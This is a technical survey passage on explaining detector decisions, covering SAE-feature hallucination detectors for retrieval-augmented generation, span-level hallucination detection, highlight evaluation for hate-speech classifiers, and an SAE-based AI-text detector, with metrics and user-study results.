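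Max pooling then leaves one number per feature, the peak h_j. Llama2-7B has roughly 131,000 of these, and RAGLens keeps the 1,000 with the highest mutual information with the label. The label is a human judgment of whether the answer contains a hallucination. Most labels come from RAGTruth, a collection of nearly 18,000 model-written answers in which people marked the unsupported passages. Mutual information measures how much knowing a feature's peak reduces uncertainty about the label. If half the answers contain hallucinations, a feature that separates them perfectly scores 1 bit and an irrelevant one scores 0. The measure ignores the direction of the relationship, so RAGLens also keeps features that are high on well-supported answers. It scores each feature separately, so several near-duplicates can all be kept.

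The classifier on top is a generalized additive model (GAM), a sum of one learned curve per feature:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(h₁) + f₂(h₂) + … + f_K(h_K)

Here p is the predicted probability of a hallucination and β₀ is a constant. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. A GAM learns the shape of each curve from the data, here by fitting many small decision trees one after another. The height of the curve is the feature's contribution to the score. For example, a peak of 2 might add 0.1, a peak of 4 might add 1.5, and a peak of 8 only 1.6.

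Fitting curves instead of straight lines to the same features raised AUROC by 0.04 to 0.05 on the three kinds of task in RAGTruth (summaries, answers to questions, and descriptions of structured data). More complicated classifiers that let features interact did worse than the GAM, so the additive form, which makes the contributions easy to read, apparently did not reduce accuracy.

RAGLens highlights the tokens on which the features behind the flag peaked. This works for a feature that raised the score by being active. But the curves are centred on zero, so a feature can also raise the score by being absent. If an answer lacks a feature that normally accompanies well-supported text, its absence may be a good reason for the flag, but there is no token to highlight for it.

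### Why a peak suits rare activations

Suppose a feature is active on any given token with probability p₁ if the answer contains a hallucination and p₀ if it doesn't. The chance that the feature activates at least once in an answer of T tokens is

1 − (1 − p)^T ≈ Tp

as long as Tp is small. Pooling over the whole answer therefore makes a tiny difference per token about T times as large. Xiong and colleagues prove that if activations are independent across tokens and Tp̄ is well below 1, the mutual information between the feature's peak and the label is approximately

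I ≈ [π(1 − π) / (2 ln 2)] · T(p₁ − p₀)² / p̄

where π is the share of answers that contain a hallucination and p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₀. Take an answer of 100 tokens, with p₁ = 0.0015 and p₀ = 0.0005. The feature activates at least once in about 14% of the answers with hallucinations and 5% of the others. If the two kinds of answer are equally common, its peak carries 0.018 bits. That is very little for one feature, but the detector has a thousand of them. A detector that read only the last token would almost never see this feature at all. In the experiments, switching from the last token to max pooling raised AUROC from 0.751 to 0.819 on summaries and from 0.810 to 0.884 on answers to questions.

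However, the theorem doesn't show that the maximum is better than the average. If a feature is exactly zero on every token where it is inactive, the average and the maximum are both above zero whenever it activates on any token. The maximum is better when inactive tokens have small random values. Suppose the values on 100 tokens vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and then one of them reaches 6. The average rises by about 0.06, which is barely more than its typical chance variation of 0.05, while the maximum rises from about 1.25 to 6.

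Xiong and colleagues got their best results with values of that kind, taken from the encoder before the activation function σ sets most of them to zero. For Llama 3.2 1B, using these raw values instead of the SAE's usual feature values raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on answers with and without hallucinations) from 76.1% to 78.1% on RAGTruth and from 56.4% to 68.7% on TofuEval, a set of meeting summaries. The gain may come from features that narrowly miss the SAE's cutoff. This is a TopK SAE with k = 32, so it sets the feature in 33rd place to zero even if that feature was informative.

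For a reviewer, though, using raw values removes much of the SAE's benefit. Every feature has a raw value on every token, so a feature that would be inactive in the SAE's output can appear among the reasons for the flag. Because some token must have the highest value, the highlight can also land on a word where the feature was not active. The feature's label is less trustworthy when the feature is inactive, since GPT-5 wrote the labels largely from cases of strong activation.

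### Detection and transfer

RAGLens had an AUROC of 0.841 on answers written by Llama2-7B in RAGTruth, compared with 0.746 for ReDeEP, an earlier detector that also uses the model's internal states. Its balanced accuracy was 75.8%, so a reviewer would still see many wrong flags. On Dolly, a smaller collection, RAGLens had an AUROC of 0.876 and ReDeEP 0.795. The gap was much smaller when the larger Llama2-13B wrote and analysed the Dolly answers, with 0.857 for RAGLens and 0.842 for ReDeEP.

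These results also seem to favor SAE features over dense probes, since a probe called SAPLMA reached only 0.711 on the Llama2-7B answers in RAGTruth, but the advantage was smaller in a later comparison. In *CORTEX*, a paper about a rival detector, Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026) ran both methods on the question-answering part of RAGTruth with three newer models. SAPLMA's AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89, and RAGLens's was between 0.88 and 0.90. Xiong and colleagues also tried their own pipeline on raw activations, which did about as well as SAE features when both could use many dimensions. Raw activations fell behind as the number of dimensions shrank, especially on datasets with a single task.

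The detectors transferred unevenly to new data. Xiong and colleagues trained a Llama2-7B detector on AggreFact, which consists of summaries by older models, and tested it on RAGTruth. Its AUROC was 0.533, close to guessing, and the Llama2-13B version scored 0.467, slightly worse than guessing. The Llama2-7B detector did well in the other direction, scoring 0.802 on AggreFact after training on RAGTruth. The researchers attribute the difference to the variety of tasks in RAGTruth. Within RAGTruth, a detector trained on descriptions of structured data scored only 0.539 on summaries.

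All these tests use the same SAE and the same feature labels. The training data determines which features the detector selects and the curves it learns for them. A detector that failed to transfer could therefore show a reviewer a sensible-looking list of features, with "unsupported numbers" at the top, even though its flags were hardly better than chance.

### Where a feature fires and where its evidence lies

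Two features of Llama 3.1 8B are examples of what the explanations contain. Feature 22790 is labeled "unsupported numeric/time specifics". It was active in an answer that gave someone's age as 34 when the source mentioned no age, and in one that gave a release month when the source had no release schedule. A stronger peak activation raises the predicted probability of a hallucination. Feature 17721, labeled "grounded, high-salience tokens", lowers that probability. It was active on "arrested" in an answer that repeated the source's statement that someone "could be arrested on the spot".

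In the phrase "at the age of", feature 22790 peaks on "of", before the model has written the unsupported number. Other features fire later. Feature 71784 of Llama2-13B, which responds to unsupported opening hours and ratings, typically activates only once the false detail has begun to appear. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the distance between the peak and the hallucinated words varies between features and examples, so an operator can't correct for it by moving every highlight one word to the right.

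The activation at "of" can reflect any earlier token, including those in the documents, so a highlight marks where a problem appeared in the model's activations. The unsupported words and the relevant facts in the documents may both be elsewhere.

Furumai and colleagues provide some evidence that the indirect routes matter. Their detector runs a model on the same answer with and without the documents and records how much each token's activation changes. A token that the documents support should change more coherently than an invented one. But a later sentence may draw on a fact that the answer has already stated, in which case the documents affect it mainly through earlier answer tokens. To separate the two routes, the researchers compute

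c_i = Δh_i − Σ_{j<i} α_ij Δh_j

where Δh_i is the change at token i and α_ij is the attention that token i pays to an earlier answer token j. With Qwen3-8B on RAGTruth's questions, giving the classifier c_i as well as Δh_i raised average precision from 0.473 to 0.534. (Average precision summarises how many of the tokens a detector ranks highest are truly hallucinated. A random ranking would score about 0.05 here, because few tokens are.)

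Xiong and colleagues tested more directly whether a feature depends on the documents. They chose three hallucinated answers on which feature 37877, a Llama 3.1 8B feature for unsupported numbers, was highly active, then edited the documents by hand and left the answers unchanged. When they changed a restaurant's Saturday closing time to 16:00, which made the answer's description true, activation on the same words fell. When they instead changed the opening time to 9:30, which left the description wrong, activation stayed high. A similar pair of edits to a news story about a military medal had the same result. In the third case, an answer about the temperature of boiling sugar, activation fell when they made the passage agree with the answer, and also when they removed the passages. The feature therefore seems to respond to a mismatch with supplied documents rather than to doubtful numbers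 in general.

This is roughly the reverse of a rewording test. The answer's words stay the same while their relation to the source changes, so a good explanation should change too. The edits that left the answer wrong are a useful control because they show that not every edit lowers the activation. But these are three hand-picked cases of one feature, and the paper shows the activations only as shades of red, without values.

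In a further experiment, the researchers set feature 22790 to chosen values on the token "of" and let the model continue. The model wrote "25" with the feature at 0, "30" at −20, and "an unspecified age" at 20. In a second case, the source gave no release date, and the model invented the year 2016 at −20 but avoided a specific date at 0 and 20. Raising the feature made the answers more careful, so a reviewer who sees it at the top of the list shouldn't conclude from its name, "unsupported numbers", that it made the model invent the number. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the feature reflects the model's awareness of a possible hallucination.

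Mutual information can't distinguish such a warning signal from a cause, since both occur alongside hallucinations. *HalluSAE* (2026) instead scores each feature by how far it pushes the model towards the false token and away from the correct one, and keeps the 100 highest-scoring features out of 131,072. Feature 22790 might well get a negative score.

### Whether the marks help with revision

If the highlights identify real problems, they should help in correcting the answer. Xiong and colleagues tested this by having Llama2-7B revise 450 of its own answers from RAGTruth. One prompt told the model only that its answer contained hallucinations and asked for a revision. The other also listed the spans that RAGLens had highlighted. Three language models judged the results, and two people judged a subset of 45 answers, agreeing 78.3% of the time.

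| Share of answers judged to contain a hallucination | Original | After a warning | After a warning with marked spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges (45 answers) | 71.1% | 62.2% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.8% | 42.2% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| o3 | 64.4% | 60.4% | 58.9% |

The human percentages correspond to 32, 28 and 25 answers out of 45. The marked spans account for a difference of three answers (28 versus 25), which could easily be chance. Results from all three language-model judges followed the same order on a larger sample, which makes a small benefit fairly believable.

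The benefit is harder to attribute to marking the right words, because the experiment had no condition in which the model received randomly chosen spans. A prompt that flags specific phrases may lead to a more thorough revision than a general warning, whichever phrases it flags. The model can also remove hallucinations by cutting content or becoming vague, which would appear as an improvement in the reported rates.

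### Scoring marks against human ones

RAGLens's highlights can also be checked against the words that people marked in RAGTruth. Xiong and colleagues did not report this comparison. Furumai and colleagues did, but they first modified RAGLens to score individual tokens, so their result shows how well its kind of feature can locate hallucinations, not how accurate the original highlights are. On RAGTruth's questions, the modified version had an average precision of 0.42 to 0.46, compared with 0.05 for a random ranking, 0.39 to 0.42 for SAPLMA, and 0.55 to 0.59 for Furumai and colleagues' own detector.

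Part of the shortfall arises because people mark continuous phrases, while a feature may peak on one token and vanish on the next. Furumai and colleagues smooth the scores by assuming that neighbouring tokens have the same label with a probability of 0.993. Smoothing alone lifted the modified RAGLens to between 0.51 and 0.53, but it can also merge two separate errors and the correct text between them into one long highlight. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) hypothesizes that the first hallucinated token carries a stronger signal than those that follow, because the model writes the rest in a context that is already false. If so, scores within a phrase are likely to be uneven.

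Detectors built to find spans usually receive a different score, based on characters. If Ŝ is the set of characters the detector marked and S* the set that people marked, then

precision = |Ŝ ∩ S*| / |Ŝ|

recall = |Ŝ ∩ S*| / |S*|

span F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A feature might highlight only "of" in "at the age of 34". If the annotators marked just "34", span F1 is 0, even though the highlight is one word away and correctly warns of an error. If they marked the whole 16-character phrase, precision is 1, recall is 2/16, and span F1 is 0.22. Span F1 depends heavily on where annotators draw boundaries, especially for short errors such as numbers and dates. It measures agreement with people about which words are wrong, so an explanation can get a low span F1 even if it faithfully accounts for the detector's score.

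*LettuceDetect* (2025) introduced a detector that reads the documents and the answer together and classifies each answer token as supported or not. Another approach trains a language model by reinforcement learning to reason about the answer and then list the unsupported spans. RL4HS does this with span F1 as the basis of the reward. Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, add a teacher model that asks guiding questions during training when the student gets a span wrong. They report these results on all of RAGTruth, with two general-purpose OpenAI models from 2025 for comparison:

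| Detector | Precision | Recall | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPO, 4 billion parameters | 67.3 | 59.8 | 63.3 |
| LettuceDetect, large version | 64.9 | 54.0 | 58.9 |
| RL4HS, 14 billion parameters | 60.5 | 56.3 | 58.3 |
| o3 | 43.8 | 63.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5 | 30.7 | 71.1 | 42.9 |

GPT-5 found more of the hallucinated text than any other system in the table, but less than a third of what it marked matched the human annotations. Some of the unmatched text may have been questionable in ways the annotators overlooked, and Dong and colleagues guard against mistakes in the training annotations by not pushing their model to match them perfectly. Small differences between systems also call for some caution, because RAGTruth's published code did not include the span-level evaluation and the LettuceDetect team had to write its own. These figures can't be compared with the average precision of the modified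 RAGLens, which uses tokens, covers only questions and doesn't require a threshold.

The best of these detectors locate errors more directly than RAGLens, but a token classifier highlights text without naming a reason. The reviewer also has to search the documents for evidence. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) tries to remedy this by linking suspicious fragments to explicit evidence in the source.

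Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, detect hallucinations by searching the source for evidence of each answer token. Their model hides one answer token at a time and finds the source token that best matches the gap. If the best match is weak, the model marks the answer token as hallucinated. Otherwise, the match serves as evidence. On questions, the method found 82.7% of the hallucinated text, compared with 62.1% for LettuceDetect, but its span F1 was lower, at 54.8 compared with 64.4.

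One of the two researchers then checked 700 words by hand. For 455 of the 588 supported words, the best match was either the exact evidence or a token in a relevant sentence. The method did far worse on the 41 words that contradicted the source, missing 32 and pointing to useful evidence for only five. This is probably because a false detail often has a close counterpart in the document. The restaurant's Saturday closing time is an error of this kind.

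## Hate-speech detectors: highlighted words, human marks and deletion tests

A hate-speech detector usually judges a post from its text alone, with no source document to check it against, so highlighting words in the post is a natural way to explain a flag. Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.92 to the invented post "The new family at number 9 are immigrants. Parasites, all of them." A moderator would probably expect to see "Parasites, all of them" highlighted, and perhaps "immigrants" too, because the target is part of what makes the insult hate speech.

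Researchers compare the highlighted words with words that people marked, which measures plausibility. They also delete the highlighted words and have the detector score the post again, which is meant to measure faithfulness, or whether the detector used those words.

### Four ways to choose the words

Gradient-based methods measure how much the score would change if a word's representation changed slightly. If e_t is the list of numbers that represents token t at the network's input, and s is the score, a common formula for the token's importance is

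a_t = e_t · ∂s/∂e_t

The tokens with the highest values become the highlight. In *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of this kind, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) write that gradients have a clear meaning but can behave counterintuitively. For example, if either of two insults in a post would be enough for a score near 1, a small change to one hardly moves the score, so both may look unimportant. A variant, integrated gradients, reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over a series of inputs between a blank text and the real one.

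Attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others, are easier to obtain because the detector already computes them. But BERT, the language model behind many hate-speech detectors, has 12 sets of these weights in each of its 12 layers, so someone has to choose which to display. A common choice is the last layer's weights for the summary token that BERT places at the start of every text. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, compared this with an average over all tokens. The average worked better on English posts, but the summary token worked better on Portuguese ones.

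A high attention weight on a word doesn't show that the word affected the model's decision. DeYoung and colleagues point out that the weights apply to representations that already mix information from several words. This mixing is also why an SAE feature can activate most strongly away from the words that are its evidence. DeYoung and colleagues also cite work in which researchers deliberately trained models to have misleading attention weights.

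One can also build the detector from two networks, one that selects words and another that scores the post from those words alone. DeYoung and colleagues consider such highlights faithful by construction because the second network receives nothing else. That holds for the second network, but the selector receives the whole post and could in principle classify it as hateful, then pass on an arbitrary word that the second network has learned to associate with hate. The selector may also leave out words that help indicate the label. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) describes a remedy in which a third network predicts the label from the unselected words, and training rewards the selector for making that prediction fail.

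The simplest method is to ask a language model to classify the post and quote its evidence. This procedure does not tie the quotation to the computation that produced the label. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on such self-explanations, adds that asking for an explanation may change the decision.

These methods can also be combined. *ToxiTrace* (2026) detects toxic Chinese posts. It finds rough spans by looking for sharp rises and falls in a classifier's importance scores, then uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to refine them. The refined spans should be easier to read than scattered words, but their boundaries partly depend on what Gemini labels as toxic.

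### Words that people marked

Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) introduced HateXplain, the standard collection of human marks, as the first hate-speech benchmark with marked words and phrases. It contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, a social network. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If most of them chose hateful or offensive, two or three annotators highlighted the words that justified the label, marking about 5.5 of a post's 23 tokens on average.

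The researchers collected the posts by searching for words on a list of hateful and offensive terms, so the evidence is often a slur. Three words from the hate-speech highlights appear in 30% of hateful posts. A program that looked up slurs would probably match the human marks fairly well, and the dataset is a weak test of highlights for hate speech without slurs.

People also disagree about which words are evidence. Muscato and colleagues found an average overlap of only 0.35 between annotators on HateXplain, using the same Jaccard measure as for feature lists. For one post that attacks supporters of immigration as "idiot liberal progressives", two of the three annotators marked nine different words between them and agreed on four. Only one of the three marked "idiot", and that annotator called the post offensive, while the other two called it hate speech.

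Researchers then have to merge these marks into a reference. A majority vote would drop "idiot", but *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) takes every word that anyone marked, which would keep it. The merging rule therefore determines whether a detector gains or loses credit for highlighting "idiot". Agreement was much higher, at 0.67, between the two experts who marked a Portuguese dataset of comments about Brazilian politicians.

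The labels aren't very reliable either. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that a detector's predictions differed from the HateXplain labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two specialists reviewed these posts and judged 335 of the labels problematic, including "normal" labels on posts with derogatory language about a group. They reviewed only these posts, so they would have missed any bad labels that matched the detector's predictions.

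The other well-known collection comes from a 2021 competition, SemEval-2021 Task 5, in which teams had to find the words that made online comments from the Civil Comments collection toxic. The marks are character positions, so for "You're just silly." the answer is characters 12 to 16, counting from zero. *ToxiSpanSE* (2023) reports that 91 teams entered and that the winner's F1 was 70.83%, while another system scored 70.77%.

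Some toxic comments have no words to mark. *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) counts 485 of these among the 7,939 training comments. Palliser Sans and Rial Farràs, in *HLE-UPC at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), note that toxicity sometimes comes from a whole expression whose individual words are harmless.

The scores used for HateXplain compare the tokens a detector highlights with the tokens people marked. If people marked the four words "Parasites, all of them" in the example post and a detector highlighted "immigrants" and "Parasites", then, ignoring punctuation, precision is 1/2, recall is 1/4, and token F1 is 0.33. A stricter score, IOU F1, counts a highlighted span as a match only if its Jaccard overlap with a human span exceeds 0.5. Here the overlap is 1/5, so the highlight is a miss. Highlighting "Parasites, all of" would raise the overlap to 3/4 and count as a match. Scattered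 words therefore score badly on IOU F1 even when many of them are right. Mathew and colleagues' BERT detector, using attention highlights, had a token F1 of 0.497 but an IOU F1 of 0.130.

### Deleting the highlighted words

DeYoung and colleagues defined two deletion scores, neither of which needs human marks. If m(x) is the detector's score for the full text x, and r is the highlighted part, then

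comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose the example post scores 0.92 in full, 0.31 without "Parasites, all of them", and 0.80 when that phrase is the entire text. Comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61, so deleting the highlighted phrase removes most of the score. Sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.80 = 0.12, so the phrase alone nearly reproduces the score. Lower sufficiency is better, despite the name, and it is negative when the highlighted words score higher alone than the full post does.

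Longer highlights have an advantage, because highlighting the entire post would give a perfect sufficiency of 0 and usually a high comprehensiveness. Mathew and colleagues avoid this by always testing the five highest-ranked tokens, about as many as people marked. DeYoung and colleagues average over several lengths, from the top 1% of tokens to the top 50%, and compare the result with a random ranking. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, attention scored 0.037 for comprehensiveness and the random ranking scored 0.034, so the attention highlights were barely better than random by this measure. LIME, which ranks words by testing altered copies of the text, scored 0.212.

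Mathew and colleagues applied both kinds of check to HateXplain. They also trained some detectors to focus attention on the words people had marked.

| Detector and highlighting method | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network trained on human marks, attention | 0.506 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| Same network, LIME | 0.407 | 0.343 | −0.075 |
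| BERT, attention | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| Same BERT, LIME | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT trained on human marks, attention | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| Same BERT, LIME | 0.452 | 0.500 | 0.004 |

The most reliable comparisons are between two highlighting methods for the same detector. For the recurrent network, an older type of language model, attention matched the human marks better, but LIME did better on both deletion scores. The pattern was less clear for ordinary BERT, where attention was slightly ahead on comprehensiveness and LIME on sufficiency. Comparing different detectors is riskier, because a detector that starts with higher scores can drop more when words are deleted.

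### Faithful highlights that no person would choose

The two checks can also disagree because the detector is bad. Suppose a detector scores another invented post, "A gay couple at number 9 brought us a cake," at 0.92, then 0.31 without "gay", and 0.80 for "gay" alone. These scores are the same as before, and the highlight on "gay" is a faithful explanation. But no person would mark that word as evidence of hate, because the post isn't hateful. The low agreement with people comes from the detector's error, and a more plausible-looking highlight would only hide that error.

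Mathew and colleagues cite earlier findings that detectors can classify harmless posts as toxic because they mention a group that is often attacked. Overlap scores are poorly suited to catching this error because HateXplain has no human marks on normal posts. On hateful posts, annotators often mark the group's name along with the insult, so a detector that relied entirely on the name could still get partial credit.

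Mathew and colleagues therefore measured this bias separately, by checking how well a detector ranks toxic posts that don't mention a group above normal posts that do. A combined AUROC across groups rose from 0.709 for BERT to 0.745 for the version trained on human marks, so that version was less biased by this measure. But its attention highlights agreed less with people, as the table shows.

Newer training methods have made attention much more like human marks. In Muscato and colleagues' experiments, a method called SRA scored a token F1 of 0.651 on HateXplain, compared with 0.411 for Mathew and colleagues' version of BERT. Comprehensiveness barely changed, from 0.424 to 0.417, although sufficiency improved from 0.160 to −0.013. If a developer has trained attention to match human marks, close agreement with those marks is no longer good evidence that the highlight explains the score.

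### Text the detector never saw

Deletion tests have their own serious weakness, because they often produce text unlike the whole posts in the detector's training data. Removing "Parasites, all of them" leaves an ordinary sentence, but removing the five highest-ranked tokens from a longer post usually leaves a broken one, and keeping only those five leaves disconnected words. The detector's score may then fall because the evidence is gone or because the text has become strange, and the test doesn't show which.

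*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how badly this can distort the results. The researchers gave a model an extra component that detects texts with missing words and changes the model's output on them. On a dataset of medical trial reports, comprehensiveness rose from 0.13 to 0.61 for attention highlights and from 0.05 to 0.65 for random highlights, while the model's F1 on complete texts stayed at 58.2. Ordinary detectors aren't built this way, but the experiment shows that a meaningless highlight can get a high comprehensiveness score.

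The easiest precaution is to compare each highlight with random deletions of the same length. This would have exposed this trick, because random highlights scored even higher than those based on attention. The comparison is less helpful when removing important words damages a sentence more than removing random ones does.

Retraining the detector on texts with words removed, as in ROAR, makes the fragments used in a deletion test resemble its training data. However, the test then measures the retrained detector instead of the one that flagged the text. That may be acceptable for comparing highlighting methods, but it is a poor way to check the explanation of a single decision.

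Another proposal is to perturb every token in proportion to its importance instead of deleting some tokens, which also avoids an arbitrary cutoff. Muscato and colleagues used both versions on HateXplain, and the choice changed which detector looked better. With ordinary deletion, SRA had better (lower) sufficiency than a rival method, MRP (−0.013 against 0.067). With proportional perturbation, MRP was ahead (0.145 against 0.283). It isn't obvious which result to believe, because partly perturbed tokens are also absent from the detector's training data. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency tend to agree, because they are negatively correlated and lower sufficiency is better, although Muscato and colleagues describe the correlation as a trade-off.

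A good replacement word keeps the text natural. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, wanted small edits that would turn hateful tweets into harmless ones. An automatic editing system distorted the meaning or produced nonsense, and ChatGPT's edits strayed too far from the original, so the researchers wrote the edits themselves. The choice of replacement also matters, because changing "Parasites" to "Teachers" would test something quite different from changing it to "Nuisances".

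### Evidence quoted by language models

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit a text so that their own classification of it would change. Larger models succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success rate, and their edits overlapped more with the words that people had marked. This test avoids broken text, but a successful edit shows only that the new wording gets a different label. If a model flagged the post about number 9 because of "immigrants", replacing the insult with a compliment might still change the label, which would wrongly suggest that the insult was the original reason.

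*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites earlier work in which importance scores calculated from the model were more faithful than explanations the model gave when prompted. *From Plausible to Actionable* questions whether deletion tests suit quoted evidence, partly because small differences in the prompt can change a language model's answer, so a change after deletion may have little to do with the deleted words.

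Agreement with people is easier to measure. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) compared language models with SpanBERT, a much smaller model trained to mark toxic spans. SpanBERT did best, GPT-4o came close, and the other language models did much worse. Step-by-step reasoning usually increased recall, but the models marked more words and were less precise, which makes it harder for a reviewer to see at a glance what is wrong.

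Those models are now old, but newer ones still have the problem. *From Triage to Impact* (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, to extract evidence from Persian hate speech. They were better at finding the words behind an explicit tactic than those behind a more abstract moral judgment. Reasoning gave no consistent advantage here either. The models' best single match with the human spans was consistently better than their average match, so they could often find one good piece of evidence without reproducing everything people marked.

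A low match between a model's marks and a person's may be no worse than the match between two people. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) compared language models with skilled human annotators in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, using three marking tasks that included propaganda techniques but not hate speech. The models' marks agreed only moderately with the annotators' marks, but the models made errors about as often as skilled crowdworkers. The overlap between HateXplain's own annotators was 0.35, so it would be sensible to compare the model's overlap with one person to that person's overlap with another.

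### Whether highlights help reviewers decide

The best evidence from working moderators is about speed. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, had 25 professional moderators at Snapchat each judge 2,400 posts. A third of the posts came without an explanation, a third with the general policy rule the post supposedly broke, and a third with highlighted spans tagged as, for example, the target or a dehumanising comparison. The tagged spans saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the usual 18 seconds, with no significant change in accuracy. The policy text saved no time. Afterwards, 84% of the moderators said they preferred the tagged spans.

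Nine of the 25 moderators were significantly faster with tagged spans, 13 showed no significant difference and three were slower. The three slower moderators had all seen the tagged spans first, when they may still have been getting used to unfamiliar posts.

This study is not good evidence that current detectors would bring the same benefit. The explanations came from human annotations, and the researchers deliberately made only a tenth of them wrong for posts that did break the rules. They considered the best available model for producing such explanations, which had an F1 of about 53%, too poor to use. The experiment also had no condition with untagged highlights, so much of the benefit may have come from the tags.

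Bad highlights could do harm. *HoT* (2025), a study of highlights in answers to maths and reading questions, cites earlier work in which low-quality highlights made people less accurate on classification tasks. The highlights tested in *HoT* cut the time people spent checking answers by nearly 25%. Moderators may already pay too much attention to obviously offensive words. In the *HateBuffer* (2025) study, participants who could see the offensive wording often used explicit expressions to decide whether a comment was hate speech. Highlighting the same expressions could reinforce this habit, including on posts that quote a slur to condemn it.

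Highlights may also make the work less unpleasant. Nguyen and colleagues had 283 online participants judge 12 tweets that a detector had flagged as anti-Asian hate. Negative feelings increased by an average of 1.7 points among people who saw LIME highlights and 3.4 points among those who saw no explanation. The researchers suggest that highlights let people avoid reading the whole tweet closely. That could also lead to mistakes, since half of these tweets were not hateful and people presumably needed the context to recognize this. The researchers also report that people were more accurate with highlights than with edited versions of the tweets, but the average accuracies, 47.6% and 46.5%, are too close to produce the effect size they give.

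A more recent experiment did find that written explanations substantially improved accuracy. *ComplLLM* (2026) trains a language model to point out information missing from the advice a decision-maker already has. The researchers asked 232 people to judge whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic, by the standard of the majority of a large pool of annotators. Everyone saw the verdict of one demographic group from that pool. Participants were right 49.8% of the time with only this verdict, and 60.9% of the time when ComplLLM's signals were added. Adding a stronger model's bare prediction didn't help (48.2%), even though it was in theory the most informative aid. Neither did adding signals from HypotheSAEs (48.0%), a method that uses SAEs to find patterns in text. HypotheSAEs wasn't designed to complement the verdict participants already had, so SAE features chosen for that purpose could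 still help.

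## An AI-text detector rebuilt from named features

Highlighting "Parasites, all of them" helps a moderator judge whether the phrase is hateful, but highlighting "particularly" in an essay flagged as machine-written is of little help to a teacher, because people use the word too. The signs of machine writing are often habits spread over a whole text, and many have no familiar name, so named features could be more useful here than highlights alone. Dugan and colleagues build a new detector that can use only features with a tested label, so every contribution to its score has a description.

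### Earlier attempts with ready-made features

Two earlier studies used SAEs that other people had trained. Scher (2024), in *Initial Experiments Using SAEs to Help Detect AI Generated Text*, took abstracts of scientific papers, half written by people and half by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and cut each to 49 tokens. A logistic regression on the SAE features of GPT-2 Small, averaged over the tokens, had an F1 of 0.944. The same method scored 0.924 on raw activations, 0.909 on counts of words and phrases, and 0.661 on standard linguistic measures such as reading ease. Using only the best four of the 24,576 SAE features also worked well.

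Naming those four features was harder. One first seemed to respond to texts about attacks and security, but a few weeks later it seemed to respond to grammatical mistakes. The machine-written abstracts also all came from GPT-3.5 Turbo with similar prompts, so the features may reflect that model's abstracts more than machine writing in general.

Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, with its published Gemma Scope SAEs. Their texts came from COLING, a 2025 competition dataset that combines human writing with text from dozens of language models. They added up each feature's activations over all tokens and trained XGBoost, a classifier made of many small decision trees, on the totals. This classifier did better than an XGBoost classifier trained on averaged raw activations,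 including on unfamiliar texts, and 1–2% of the features accounted for most of its performance.

Some features were good detectors by themselves. Checking whether feature 3608 was active anywhere in a text gave a macro F1 of 0.98 on medical texts. But the same check scored only 0.62 on scientific abstracts and did worse than chance on texts by older models such as Flan and T0.

The right name for feature 3608 is also uncertain. People who read the texts with the highest totals concluded that it responds to numbers, brackets and other characters that belong in scientific writing but are out of place. The public catalogue Neuronpedia linked it to mathematical expressions. Kuznetsov and colleagues also tried steering, adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations as it generated text. They used GPT-4o to compare the results, and it described the feature as controlling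 how complicated the sentences are.

These descriptions may all be partly right, because they describe different things. Steering shows how the feature affects the model's output, while a reviewer needs to know what in the text activates it. Kuznetsov and colleagues also point out that steering changes the feature on every token, although in real text it is active on only a few. One text with a very high total for feature 3608 was a list of graduation tips that broke down into bare numbers, counting up to 90. This text fits the description based on reading much better than the one based on steering.

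### From a text to a list of reasons

Dugan and colleagues also start from Gemma 2 2B and Gemma Scope. They take 16,384 features from each of layers 7, 13, 17 and 22. Max pooling then turns each text into a list of 65,536 numbers, most of them zero. They then remove every feature whose label scores below 0.7 for how well it predicts the feature's activation.

They remove badly labelled features before training the classifier, so it can use only the features that remain. If an operator trained on all the features and just hid the badly labelled ones from the display, those features would still affect the score, and the reviewer would see an incomplete account. In the experiments on peer reviews, between about 11,000 and 39,000 features passed the filter, depending on the version of the detector.

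The classifier is a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero. After each training step, every weight w becomes

sign(w) · max(|w| − ηλ, 0)

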